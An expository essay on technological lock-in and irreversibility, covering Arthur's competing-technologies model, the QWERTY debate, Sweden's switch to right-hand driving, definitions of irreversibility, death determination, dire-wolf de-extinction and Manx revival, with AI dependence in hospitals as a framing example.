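# Costly reversal and true irreversibility in technological lock-in

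## How technologies become locked in

Technological lock-in occurs when users keep a technology because switching away from it has become costly, whether or not a better one exists. Economists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly through standards such as keyboard layouts and railway gauges, and people now worry about it in artificial intelligence (AI) too.

Some locked-in technologies can be replaced if a society spends enough money. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Baldwin, in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, put the cost at over 600 million kronor, then about $120 million. Other changes may be irreversible because the necessary knowledge is lost. From the seventh century on, the Byzantine navy burned enemy ships with a liquid called Greek fire. The empire confined the recipe to a few people, the knowledge seems to have died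 with them, and historians still disagree about what the liquid contained.

### Increasing returns to adoption

In most textbook markets, a product's costs rise as it succeeds. The economist Arthur's *Increasing Returns* gives the example of hydroelectric power in Norway. As power companies use up the good sites, each further dam costs more, so hydropower ends up sharing the market with petroleum. Other technologies instead become more attractive as more people adopt them. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, and it has several sources.

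One way a technology becomes locked in is through learning by use. Engineers see what goes wrong with machines in service and improve the next version. The economic historian Puffert cites the light-water nuclear reactor, a design that came from submarine power plants and that governments rushed into civilian use during the Cold War. Every plant gave engineers more experience with that design, which made it the sensible choice for the next plant, although other designs might have turned out better with as much development.

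Scale contributes to lock-in by lowering the cost of each unit. A railway that carries more freight can spread its fixed costs over more tons, charge less, and draw more customers away from the roads.

With network effects, the gain comes directly from other users. A telephone is worth more when more people have one. Network effects can also arise without a physical network. Some farmers control pests with predatory insects, but pesticide drifting over from a neighbour's field kills those insects, so farmers have a reason to use the same method as their neighbours.

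Complementary equipment can also lock in a technology, and railway track is the classic case. George Stephenson, the British engineer, built his early railways with the rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had worked with that gauge on a coal tramway near Newcastle. Over half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge. None of the original equipment is still running, but the gauge has persisted because a railway never replaces all its track and rolling stock at once, so anything new has to fit what is already there. Puffert regards the mere durability of equipment as a trivial cause of persistence, since it ends when the equipment wears out, whereas the need for compatibility can preserve a gauge long after that.

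Switching costs are what a user must spend or give up to leave a technology: new equipment, retraining, and the loss of compatibility until others follow. These costs tend to grow the longer users wait. Estimates for Sweden's switch to driving on the right rose from 16 million kronor in 1943 to 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959, and the final cost in 1967 was 600 million. Inflation explains only a small part of that rise. Slightly more than half of the final sum went on converting buses, trams and other vehicles, and about 40 percent went on streets and traffic controls. Sweden had been adding to its stock of both for decades.

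### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

Increasing returns make it hard to predict which technology will prevail. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and there is no rule of the road. Drivers will end up keeping to the same side, but a dog running into the road on the first morning might decide which. The working paper, which he later developed into a much-cited 1989 article, turned this intuition into a model.

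Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters come forward one at a time, each when the old machine gives out. They must choose on the spot, and they keep what they have chosen. Half of them, the R-types, have a natural preference for A. The other half, the S-types, prefer B. Each adopter's payoff has a fixed part, which reflects taste or circumstances, and a part that grows with the number of people who have already made the same choice:

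| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Natural preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-type | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB | A, since aR is larger than bR |
| S-type | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB | B, since bS is larger than aS |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have adopted A and B so far, and r and s measure how much each earlier adopter adds. People arrive in random order, so the next person is as likely to be an R-type as an S-type.

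Suppose each person's preferred technology is initially worth 10 to them and the other is worth 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. Ten people are waiting to choose, five of each type, and three R-types happen to be first in line.

| Arrival | Type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | R | 10 | 8 | A |
| 2nd | R | 11 | 8 | A |
| 3rd | R | 12 | 8 | A |
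| 4th | S | 11 | 10 | A |
| 5th | S | 12 | 10 | A |

The fourth person prefers B and would have chosen it if they had arrived first, but after three adoptions of A, the advantage of joining the others outweighs that preference. A's lead grows with every further choice, and all ten people end up with A. If three S-types had come first, all ten would have chosen B. If the types had alternated, the group would have split five and five. Only the order in which people choose differs between these cases. Economists call this kind of process path dependent because its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions.

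In the figures Puffert adapts from the 1989 article, every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff, so it must be more than 20 adopters ahead before it wins over people who prefer its rival. Until then, each new adopter is equally likely to be an R-type, who chooses A and raises its lead by one, or an S-type, who chooses B and lowers A's lead by one. Arthur calls the two limits absorbing barriers because once the lead crosses one, every later adopter pushes it further in the same direction. The lead is certain to cross one eventually, after about 440 adopters on average, and each technology has an even chance of winning. A technology can win even if its rival's supporters are more strongly attached. If A needs a lead of more than 60 to convert the S-types, while B needs a lead of just over 20 to convert the R-types, A still takes the whole market about one time in four.

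Small incentives stop working after that point. In the ten-person example, a subsidy of 2 on B would have been enough to keep the fourth adopter from choosing A. An S-type who came eleventh, after ten adoptions of A, would get 18 from A and 10 from B, and would need a subsidy of more than 8 to choose B. The required subsidy rises with each new adopter.

The winner can also be the worse technology. In another version of the model, everybody has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and its value rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. B starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after. If they had all chosen B, after 30 adoptions it would have been worth as much as A is after 30, and the first hundred adopters would have received a total of 1,885 instead of 1,495. Economists had generally assumed that markets choose the best technology,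 and Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with showing that this holds only under certain conditions.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people are not so short-sighted. They argued that a firm that owned B and could foresee those payoffs would sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the money later. The criticism is fair when somebody owns the technology and can guess how it will develop. But Arthur had assumed that nobody owned either technology, and Puffert replies that people lack such foresight when a technology is new. Many early railway builders wanted a local line and did not foresee that long-distance traffic would make the choice of gauge important.

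### David's three conditions and the QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) examines lock-in through the history of the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arranged the keys of his typewriter largely to stop the typebars from clashing, and in 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacture and finished the layout. QWERTY's position remained weak for years. The United States probably had no more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival makers soon offered typewriters without typebars. Some of these had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better engineering was removing the original reason for it.

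David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and was adapted to the Remington keyboard from the start. In his account, touch typing created three conditions that together produced lock-in.

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typewriter was worth buying only if the office could find typists who knew its layout, and a typist's training was worth having only if offices owned matching machines.
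- **Economies of scale.** Each office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY a slightly better layout to learn, and each new QWERTY typist made the machine a slightly better purchase, so the cost of the whole system fell as its share grew.
- **"Quasi-irreversibility of investment."** A typist who had learned one layout could learn another, but only by spending the time again, and the first investment was of little use on the new keyboard.

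The last condition affected typists more than manufacturers, who could rearrange their keys at a low and falling cost, while typists could not change their habits as easily. So between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining either, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. Human skill held the standard in place more than machinery did, which makes the case more useful for thinking about AI than its subject would suggest.

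David believed that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited wartime US Navy trials in which a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak, repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *Typing Errors* (1996), published in *Reason*, added that Dvorak had reportedly conducted the Navy experiment himself. Puffert accepts that retraining would not be worth its cost but puts QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10 percent. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, judges the layout and its national variants to have been highly efficient for their users. Lock-in does not require an inferior technology, so David's three conditions remain useful regardless of who is right about the keyboard.

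### From lock-in to dependence on AI

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, gave lock-in a more general meaning. A system is locked in when it has entered what he calls a trapping region, a set of conditions that it will not leave unless an outside event changes the incentives or the relations among the people involved. Everyone in the system may prefer a different arrangement, provided that all the others adopt it too, but they stay because none of them can count on the others to switch. Microwave transmission was one such outside event. It arrived in the 1950s and undermined the rules that governed the American telephone industry, and the break-up of AT&T eventually followed.

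This account, like Arthur's model, explains the motives of people who stay with a technology they are free to leave. The model implicitly assumes that leaving is feasible. In the ten-person example, the eleventh adopter can still choose B at its original payoff of 10, which assumes that people still know how to make B and that no supplier has closed. Arthur's adopters each choose only once, so the model can't be used to measure how hard it would be to switch back.

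For many technologies, it does little harm to assume, as the model does, that every option stays available. By the 1980s Apple was selling a computer with a built-in switch from QWERTY to the Dvorak layout. Steam cars lost to petrol cars early in the twentieth century, but a 1970 NASA study, which Arthur cites, concluded that engineers could design a steam car engine about as heavy as a conventional one. The principles were in books, and some engineers could apply them. The assumption fails for Greek fire because that option had ceased to exist.

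AI dependence is a condition in which people or institutions can no longer do a task acceptably without AI. It differs from being locked in to AI. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to read scans and fit its software, contracts and staffing around it. Dropping the system would be expensive, and the hospital may well keep it for that reason alone. If its radiologists can still read the scans themselves, the hospital is locked in but not dependent. If they have lost the skill, or have retired without trained replacements, it is dependent. Restoring the skill would then take years of training and rely on whatever teachers, records and practising radiologists still exist elsewhere.

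Increasing returns and switching costs can explain why such a hospital, or a whole society, would keep using AI. They don't explain whether it could stop if it wanted to, or what it would need to have kept to do so.

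## What makes a change irreversible

Someone who calls a hospital's switch to AI irreversible might mean that the contract runs for ten years, or that the radiologists can no longer read scans. The contract will end on a known date, but the hospital may never regain that skill.

Scientists also often leave irreversibility undefined. For *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (2024), Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues read 996 articles on human-caused environmental change. Reversibility or irreversibility played a substantial part in 91 of them, and about three quarters of those defined neither word.

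### Why the passage of time is a poor test

Every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs one way, so this sense alone does not distinguish the destruction of a forest from an afternoon of tennis. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never have that afternoon back. Similarly, a government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it cannot go back and use the land for something else that month. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, extends the point to medicine and public health.

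The objection has some support in physics. The philosopher Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks what each applies to and whether it only describes a change or also judges it. In thermodynamics, the physics of heat, nearly everything is irreversible, and Buhr and colleagues note that no real process is completely reversible. A cup of coffee that has gone cold has changed irreversibly in this sense, because its heat has spread through the room and won't gather again by itself, even though anyone can reheat the coffee.

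A careless definition can also be too narrow. If it assumes unlimited time, energy and money, people could in principle undo the effects of almost any change, so almost nothing would count as irreversible. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, therefore require a definition under which some changes are irreversible and others are not.

Sunstein resolves this by arguing that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. The man can't have Tuesday afternoon again, but if what matters is that the work gets done, he can do it on Wednesday. So the first step is to specify what would have to be restored.

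Whether a change is irreversible also depends on whom it affects. Pols and Romijn call a change irreversible *for* a particular party, which can be anything from one person to all of humanity. The effects must be likely to last for that party's lifetime or longer, and the party must lack the means to undo them and be unable to acquire those means. The change must also destroy something the party has reason to consider irreplaceable, or create something that has no equivalent. In one of their cases, Tanzania's government leased land to foreign investors for 99 years. The leases will end within the country's lifetime, but not within the lifetimes of the farmers who used the land. Pols and Romijn call such a change "locally irreversible" and reserve "universally irreversible" for changes that all of humanity together could not undo.

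A lifetime is an awkward time limit, though. A farmer's newborn child who lived to be 100 would see the same lease run out, and nobody knows how long humanity will last. It is simpler to state the period and the price that people would be prepared to pay.

A claim about irreversibility therefore needs to specify what is to return, to whom, by when and at what cost. Suppose the hospital wants to recover its ability to read scans without AI. If the software fails next Monday and nobody on the staff can read a scan, the hospital cannot recover that ability in time at any price. If the deadline were ten years away instead, it could probably recover the same ability with a training budget and teachers from elsewhere.

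### Cost, time and the probability of return

Economists have tended to define irreversibility by cost. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined a government deciding whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. They treated the logging as irreversible, meaning infinitely costly to reverse. They needed this assumption for an argument about when to delay a decision, and it keeps the mathematics simple. Few real changes fit it well. A logging company can replant the land at a moderate price, and a thousand-year-old tree might be replaced after a thousand years of growth, but no amount of money could replace it by next year.

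The French economist Claude Henry used a looser definition in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, also published in 1974. He counted a decision as irreversible if it greatly reduced the variety of later choices "for a long time". This definition covers the redwoods without requiring the cost of reversal to be infinite, and it would cover a hospital that needs ten years to retrain its staff. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how long the reduction must last or how large it must be.

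Whether a change counts as irreversible can depend on small differences in the definition. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has revised its definition of an irreversible state, and Buhr and colleagues print both versions. The older glossary compares the time a system needs to recover with the time it took to be damaged, while the newer one compares recovery time with whatever period is of interest. If an oil spill ruins a beach in a day and recovery takes ten years, the older wording, taken literally, makes the damage irreversible, because ten years is far longer than a day. Under the newer wording, the damage is reversible for someone interested in the coming century. Both versions count only natural recovery, which makes sense for oceans and ice but would be of little use for technology, since people have to rebuild factories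 and relearn skills.

Charles Perrings and William Brock, in *Irreversibility in Economics* (2009), treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, measured by the probability that a system will return to a given state within a given time. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a craft is always in one of three states: in use, dormant (nobody practises it, but some people who learned it are still alive), or lost. Each row of the table starts from one state and gives the probability that the craft will be in each of the three states ten years later.

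| State now | In use in ten years | Dormant in ten years | Lost in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dormant | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Lost | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this transition matrix, a dormant craft has a 20 percent chance of coming back into use within ten years, a 60 percent chance of still being dormant, and a 20 percent chance of being lost. If it is still dormant, the same chances apply in the next decade. The chance of a return within twenty years is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 32 percent, and within thirty years it is about 39 percent. It never rises above 50 percent, however long people wait, because in every decade the craft is as likely to be lost as revived.

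"Lost" is an absorbing state, which a system can enter but not leave. Because the craft sometimes goes dormant when in use, and is sometimes lost when dormant, it is certain to be lost eventually. Starting from when it is in use, this takes 250 years on average.

The absorbing barriers in Arthur's model are different, because his adopters could still choose the losing technology, whereas nobody can choose a lost craft.

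The probabilities also depend on what people do. If a government paid the remaining experts to teach, the chance of revival in each decade might rise to 40 percent and the chance of loss might fall to 10 percent. The craft would then have a 70 percent chance of returning within thirty years and an 80 percent chance of returning eventually. The measure leaves out cost. A village evening class and a national programme that takes a tenth of the budget could produce the same probability, so anyone who uses the measure should state the cost too.

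### Costly reversal, practical irreversibility and true irreversibility

Sunstein doubts that a clear line separates reversible changes from irreversible ones. Communities can restore many damaged places, even forests, and he suggests that the useful question is usually how much it would cost. He also accepts that restoration is sometimes literally impossible, as it is for people whom air pollution has killed. Many changes that could be undone also stay in place because nobody will pay to undo them. Changes therefore fall into three classes: those that people will pay to reverse, those that people could reverse but won't pay to, and those that nobody can reverse.

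| Class | Could anyone bring the thing back? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Costly reversal | Yes, by known means, at a large but finite cost | A hospital retrains its radiologists with teachers from elsewhere |
| Practical irreversibility | Yes, but nobody able to do it is expected to do it in the period that matters | Steam cars return to the mass market |
| True irreversibility | No available action would do it at any cost | The only copy of a letter burns before anyone has read it |

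Some costly reversals involve hysteresis, in which a system that changed with its conditions does not change back when those conditions are restored. When grassland has turned into juniper woodland, for example, restoring the old conditions may not bring the grass back, but a larger intervention might. Buhr and colleagues cite ecologists who distinguish such cases from truly irreversible ones. Others use "irreversible" more loosely. In a 2021 article on an Antarctic glacier, Rosier and colleagues followed earlier studies in calling one kind of change irreversible, so they needed a separate term, "permanently irreversible", for another kind.

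A coordination problem can belong to either of the first two classes. No Swedish driver could have switched to the right-hand side of the road alone, but the government moved everyone at once. If no authority can do that and the parties can't agree, the change is practically irreversible, even if switching together would be cheap.

Practical irreversibility is easy to confuse with true irreversibility, and doctors have argued for years about where to draw the line between them when defining death. American law, like the law in many other countries, counts people as dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all brain functions. Surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead. Some donors are patients whose doctors have withdrawn life support because it no longer helps. After the heart stops, the team waits, usually for five minutes, before a doctor declares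 death and the surgeons begin removing organs.

*When are you dead enough to be a donor?* points out that doctors could restart the ventilator after five minutes, and that in some patients circulation and breathing would then resume. The loss of these functions is therefore not strictly irreversible.

The neurologist James Bernat defends the practice by distinguishing "irreversible" from "permanent". In *How the distinction between "irreversible" and "permanent" illuminates circulatory-respiratory death determination* (2010), he calls a loss of function irreversible if it *cannot* reverse and permanent if it *will not*. After five minutes the circulation will not restart by itself, and the doctors have decided not to restart it, so the loss is permanent. Bernat argues that permanence is enough, because irreversible loss follows quickly and inevitably. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ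 Donation* adds that irreversibility does not depend on what anyone intends, while permanence depends on both intentions and actions.

This makes permanence partly a forecast of what doctors will do. *Death, unity, and the brain* objects that this test is self-fulfilling, because a heart that nobody tries to restart is much less likely to start again. It adds that hearts have restarted by themselves ten minutes or more after a failed resuscitation. But in a large study of patients who died after doctors withdrew life support, cited in *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* (Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues, 2026), the longest delay before a heart restarted was 4 minutes and 20 seconds. The five-minute wait is reasonably well supported as a forecast, but it can't show that nobody could have restarted the heart. In *The Debate over Death Determination in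 DCD*, Bernat concedes that the donors are not unequivocally dead until the loss is irreversible, but defends declaring them dead as accepted medical practice.

Much of the disagreement comes from the different meanings of "cannot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* considers a patient whose circulation a bypass machine could restore. Doctors may say they "cannot" reverse the patient's condition because the hospital has no such machine, because the patient refused resuscitation in advance, or because they know the machine would not change the outcome. "Cannot" means something different in each case, and only the lack of a machine is a matter of money.

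Medical opinion is moving towards the weaker standard of permanence. Procaccio and colleagues asked about forty experts from 18 countries to consider a series of statements, and counted each as agreed if 75 percent supported it. The panel agreed that death should mean the permanent absence of brain function, which Procaccio and colleagues say creates an impetus to revise laws that still refer to irreversibility. The panel did not agree on a definition for every country to adopt. Critics worry about conflicts of interest, since declaring death earlier gives surgeons organs in better condition.

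Permanence in Bernat's sense is practical irreversibility, meaning that a change could be reversed but nobody able to reverse it will. His argument works in a hospital because practical irreversibility becomes true irreversibility within minutes. Technologies rarely make that transition so quickly, and a century without steam cars does not show that nobody can make one.

The part of the objection about self-fulfilling forecasts is stronger outside the hospital than inside it. If a ministry decides that nobody will go back to an older method, it may stop paying people to teach it. The method then disappears, and the forecast comes true because the ministry acted on it.

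### Lost flexibility and lost originals

Even a truly irreversible change may not matter much. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but which nobody takes special precautions against. He thinks people who worry about irreversible harm have two separate concerns that often appear together.

Irreversibility matters partly because it reduces flexibility. When people are unsure how much they will value something later, it can be worth paying to keep the choice open. Someone who owns land with gold in it may find mining too expensive today, but can start digging if the cost falls. Couples have more reason to hesitate before marrying where divorce is difficult. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known quasi-option value. They often equate irreversibility with sunk costs, meaning money that nobody can recover. By that standard, spending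 on advertising is irreversible, opening a bank account is reversible, and buying a company car is partly reversible because the company can resell it at a loss.

The other concern is that something unique has been lost. People who regret the extinction of a tiger species don't think of it as losing a sum of money. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable with money. They aren't infinitely valuable, and people still decide how much to spend to save a species or see a friend, but no payment gives them the same kind of thing in return. Pols and Romijn make the related point that a loaf of bread might compensate someone for the loss of a glass of water but is no substitute for water.

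A change can reduce flexibility without destroying anything unique, or destroy something unique without reducing flexibility. A company that wastes its advertising budget can't recover the money, but it has lost nothing unique. The disappearance of a remote island under the sea may disrupt no one's plans, yet many people would have paid to prevent it. Sunstein thinks that irreversibility is better understood in terms of flexibility for climate change and uniqueness for extinction.

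For most technologies, flexibility matters more than preserving a particular tool or skill, because people want it for what it does and lose little if another does the job as well. But people value languages, old buildings and species both for their use and for themselves. When one of these is lost, money can therefore compensate some people but not others.

### Whether a replacement undoes a loss

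On 7 April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, an American biotechnology company, announced that it had brought the dire wolf, a large predator that died out about 10,000 years ago, back from extinction. Its scientists had recovered DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull, Scientific American reported. They edited cells from a grey wolf, put the edited nuclei into dog eggs, and used dogs as surrogate mothers, which gave birth to three white pups. The company announced two more on 1 December 2026, according to National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals About the Future* (2026).

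Colossal's "dire wolves" are grey wolves by genetic standards. The biologist Coyne (2026), in *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux "dire wolves"*, counts 20 edits, while grey wolves and dire wolves differ at about 12 million positions in their DNA. Five of the edits, including the one for the white coat, did not come from the dire wolf. The Wildlife Society's *Are dire wolves back and what would that mean* explains that a dire wolf gene for a light coat can cause blindness and deafness in grey wolves, so the scientists used a genetic pathway from domestic dogs instead.

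Colossal's own chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, agrees that the animals are grey wolves. In Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'*, she says that nobody can bring back an animal identical to an extinct species, and that the company had described the pups as edited grey wolves from the beginning. Colossal defends its announcement as "functional de-extinction", a claim about what the new animals can do rather than about the original species.

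There is little evidence for that claim either. A predator's function is to hunt, breed and affect the numbers of other animals. National Geographic reports that the pups live on a guarded reserve at a secret location, partly because nobody knows what would happen if they roamed free. The zoologist Philip Seddon told the Science Media Centre that they would be hand-fed in a large enclosure. So far, Colossal has restored only some of the dire wolf's appearance.

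Specialists have mostly declined to call Colossal's dire wolf a return of the species. *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), from the IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, the main international body of experts on wild dogs and wolves, praised the science but called the animal a "genetic proxy". In November 2026 the journal *Biology Letters* published an argument that animals made in this way do not count as de-extinct. Nield (2026), in *Here's Why The Dire Wolf Really Wasn't Brought Back From Extinction*, summarises this as the view that a species is more than its DNA. The loss is still truly irreversible if the species itself has to return, but Colossal has reversed it at a finite cost if a large white wolf for people to look at is enough.

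People have a better chance of restoring the function of a lost language. Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man, suggests that Pols and Romijn go too far in saying that a language is lost beyond anyone's power to reverse when its last speaker dies. The last native speaker of Manx, a fisherman named Ned Maddrell, died in 1974. But enthusiasts had learned the language from him and other old people, and a team from the Irish Folklore Commission had recorded them in 1948. Since 2001 the island has had a primary school that teaches in Manx. UNESCO listed the language as extinct in 2009, but changed the entry after pupils at the school wrote to ask what language they were writing in.

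The children can use Manx for most of what a language is for, including arguing and telling jokes, but some of it is lost. Maddrell's generation had expressions and habits of speech that nobody wrote down or recorded, and the passing of the language from parent to child was interrupted. Less survived of the Aboriginal languages of Tasmania. Colonists had written word lists for several of them, but not enough to revive any one, so the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre combined the surviving material into palawa kani, a new language that lets people speak to each other in words their ancestors used.

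Rebuilding can restore a building's function almost completely. The Frauenkirche, a large baroque church in Dresden, collapsed after the bombing of February 1945 and lay in ruins for decades. Between 1994 and 2005, builders reconstructed it from old plans and photographs for about 180 million euros, reusing several thousand of the original stones. People worship and hear concerts there again, so for the congregation the rebuilding was a costly reversal. But most of the evidence of how eighteenth-century masons cut and joined the stone is permanently lost, because only the reused stones preserve it.

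People also differ on what counts as the original. At Ise in Japan, carpenters rebuild the main shrine in fresh timber about every twenty years, and worshippers regard it as the same shrine. They would lose the original if the carpenters forgot how to build it. Pols and Romijn allow for such differences by asking whether the affected party has reason to consider a thing irreplaceable. By this test, someone could count a destroyed Eiffel Tower as lost even if Paris built an exact copy.

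Sometimes nobody can tell whether a replacement matches the original. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) counts a loss as irreparable if outsiders can never know whether a repair is good enough. The recipe for Greek fire is such a loss. Its function was recovered long ago, and modern weapons burn ships far better than the Byzantine navy did. A chemist could easily make a liquid that burns on water, but even if it matched the Byzantine recipe, nobody could confirm the match unless someone found a record of the original.

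### How new techniques move a loss from one class to another

In the nineteenth century, a person whose heart stopped could almost never be revived, but doctors can now restart many stopped hearts. *Brain death debates* (Molina Pérez, 2022) uses this history to distinguish absolute irreversibility, which no present or future technique could overcome, from relative irreversibility, which depends on the means that exist at a particular time and place. True irreversibility is relative in this sense because it is defined by whether any *available* action would work, so a claim that a change is truly irreversible needs a date. A cardiac arrest that would have been truly irreversible in 1850 may today be a case of costly reversal in a city with good hospitals, but still be truly irreversible in a village a day's drive from the nearest one.

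Absolute irreversibility is much harder to establish, because it requires knowing what future scientists will be unable to do. In 2019, researchers used a device called BrainEx to restore circulation in pigs' brains four hours after decapitation. Some cells still produced inflammatory responses, and neurons responded to an electric current. The experiment showed that some brain cell activity can return after a four-hour delay, but not that a pig could think or feel again. It therefore did not change how the loss of consciousness is classified.

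The same caution applies to extinction. Colossal first planned to produce a woolly mammoth in 2028 and now says about 2030, but Coyne is not confident in the new date either. If Colossal succeeds, Seddon expects the result to be a genetically modified Asian elephant. It might have the mammoth's thick hair and tolerance of cold, and perhaps some of the mammoth's effect on its surroundings, but the mammoth would still be extinct.

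In the craft example, suppose researchers learn to reconstruct lost crafts from old tools and finished objects, and this craft now has a 1 percent chance each decade of moving from lost to dormant. That chance replaces one of the zeros in the bottom row, so the lost state is no longer absorbing. The chance of escape is about 10 percent within a century and 63 percent within a thousand years. It is still only 1 percent within the next ten years, so the new technique makes very little difference to someone who needs the craft in that time.

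A reversible loss can also become irreversible. A dormant craft that a dozen old people could teach is expensive to revive, and after the last of them dies it may be impossible. New techniques help only if there is something left to work from. Gene editors had a tooth and a skull, the builders in Dresden had photographs and stones, and the people who revived Manx had recordings. If the Irish team had gone to the Isle of Man thirty years later, it would have found no native speakers to record.

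## Lock-in that can be undone at a cost

Most people who are locked into a technology could still leave it, because the alternative exists and somebody knows how to use it. A group leaves when the gain exceeds the reversal cost and enough of its members expect the others to leave too. Many groups stay even though the gain exceeds the reversal cost, because too few members expect the others to leave.

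### Why nobody switches alone

The gain from a better technology arrives over many years, while most of the cost comes at the start. Economists compare the two by discounting, which means valuing a dollar next year at slightly less than a dollar today. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a gain of $1 a year forever is worth $20 now.

Suppose ten hospitals exchange scans in an old file format. Each hospital gains $1,000 a year from every other hospital it can exchange scans with. A newer format would raise that to $1,500, but software for one format can't read the other, and converting costs each hospital $30,000.

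If all ten convert, each hospital's benefit rises from $9,000 to $13,500 a year. The extra $4,500 a year is worth $90,000 today, three times what the conversion costs. But a hospital that converts alone has nobody to exchange scans with, so its decision depends on how many others it expects to convert:

| Other hospitals that convert | Yearly benefit if it stays | Yearly benefit if it converts | Net gain from converting rather than staying |
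|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9,000 | $0 | −$210,000 |
| 4 | $5,000 | $6,000 | −$10,000 |
| 5 | $4,000 | $7,500 | +$40,000 |
| 9 | $0 | $13,500 | +$240,000 |

The last column takes the difference between the two yearly benefits, multiplies it by 20, and subtracts the $30,000. A hospital will convert only if it expects at least five others to do so. This threshold is a tipping point. CORE Econ's economics textbook chapter *Unit 8 Economic dynamics* compares a tipping point to the top of a hill between two valleys. A ball that rolls past the top ends up in the other valley and might remain there forever.

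A switch that stops partway is worse than no switch. If only six of the ten hospitals convert, those six get $7,500 a year each and the other four get $3,000 each, down from $9,000 each before the switch. A cautious director therefore has good reason to wait until others convert, and if all ten directors are cautious, they will wait indefinitely.

Even well-informed people who foresee a better outcome may not move towards it together. In *History vs. Expectations*, Krugman (1989) built a trade model in which either the starting position or people's expectations can decide the outcome, depending on the parameters of the economy. The economists Adsera and Ray reached a more pessimistic result by assuming that the benefits of other people's moves arrive with a delay, even a very short one. As long as those who stay don't suffer from crowding or similar harms, the economy then ends up roughly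 where short-sighted people would have taken it, however far ahead its members look. If the benefit of joining the others comes only after they have moved, each hospital director does best to convert slightly later than everyone else, so nobody goes first.

The hospitals could solve this by signing a contract to convert only once six of them have signed. No signatory then risks moving alone, and when the six convert, the other four will follow for their own benefit. The contract doesn't change the payoffs in the table, but it gives each hospital a reason to believe that the others will move.

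### Whether staying is a mistake

All ten hospitals would gain by converting together, but that doesn't mean they are wrong to stay. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees and complain that economists use evidence for the mild forms to support claims about the strong one. They illustrate all three with VHS and Betamax, two incompatible home video recorder formats that competed until VHS won the market.

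If the two formats were equally good and chance favoured VHS, early choices shaped later ones but did no harm. This is first-degree path dependence, and it is everywhere, since every economy inherits machines, laws, skills and grudges from its past. If Betamax later became the better format in ways that early buyers could not have foreseen, people might regret the choice of VHS, but they chose sensibly given what they knew. That would be second-degree path dependence. The third degree requires an error that people could have avoided. Perhaps most early buyers preferred Betamax and none of them knew that the others did too, or perhaps everyone today knows that a switch would bring more than it costs and still nobody switches. (Liebowitz and Margolis themselves deny that VHS was notably inferior.)

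Their test for the third degree is whether the error is "remediable", meaning that a feasible arrangement for reaching the better outcome exists or once existed. The cost of making the arrangement counts like any other cost. Together the ten hospitals would gain $600,000 from converting, after paying for the conversion. If the meetings and legal work needed to bind them all to a date cost $100,000, they should convert, and failing to do so is an error. If that work costs $700,000, staying with the old format is the best they can do.

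The test for third-degree path dependence is useful because people who complain about a bad standard often compare it with a better one while ignoring what it would have cost to get it. But the test also counts alternatives that were available only in the past, so a case can qualify even if no switch would be worth its cost today. A decision about whether to switch now depends only on current costs and gains.

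Castaldi and Dosi, in *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty*, call this way of reading history Panglossian, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best. They object that its main proof is an assumption that rational people would not have allowed anything worse than the best available outcome. If a standard's survival is taken as proof that replacing it would cost too much, no evidence could reveal a mistake. The objection no longer applies when someone estimates the cost of switching independently, as Sweden's government did several times before 1967.

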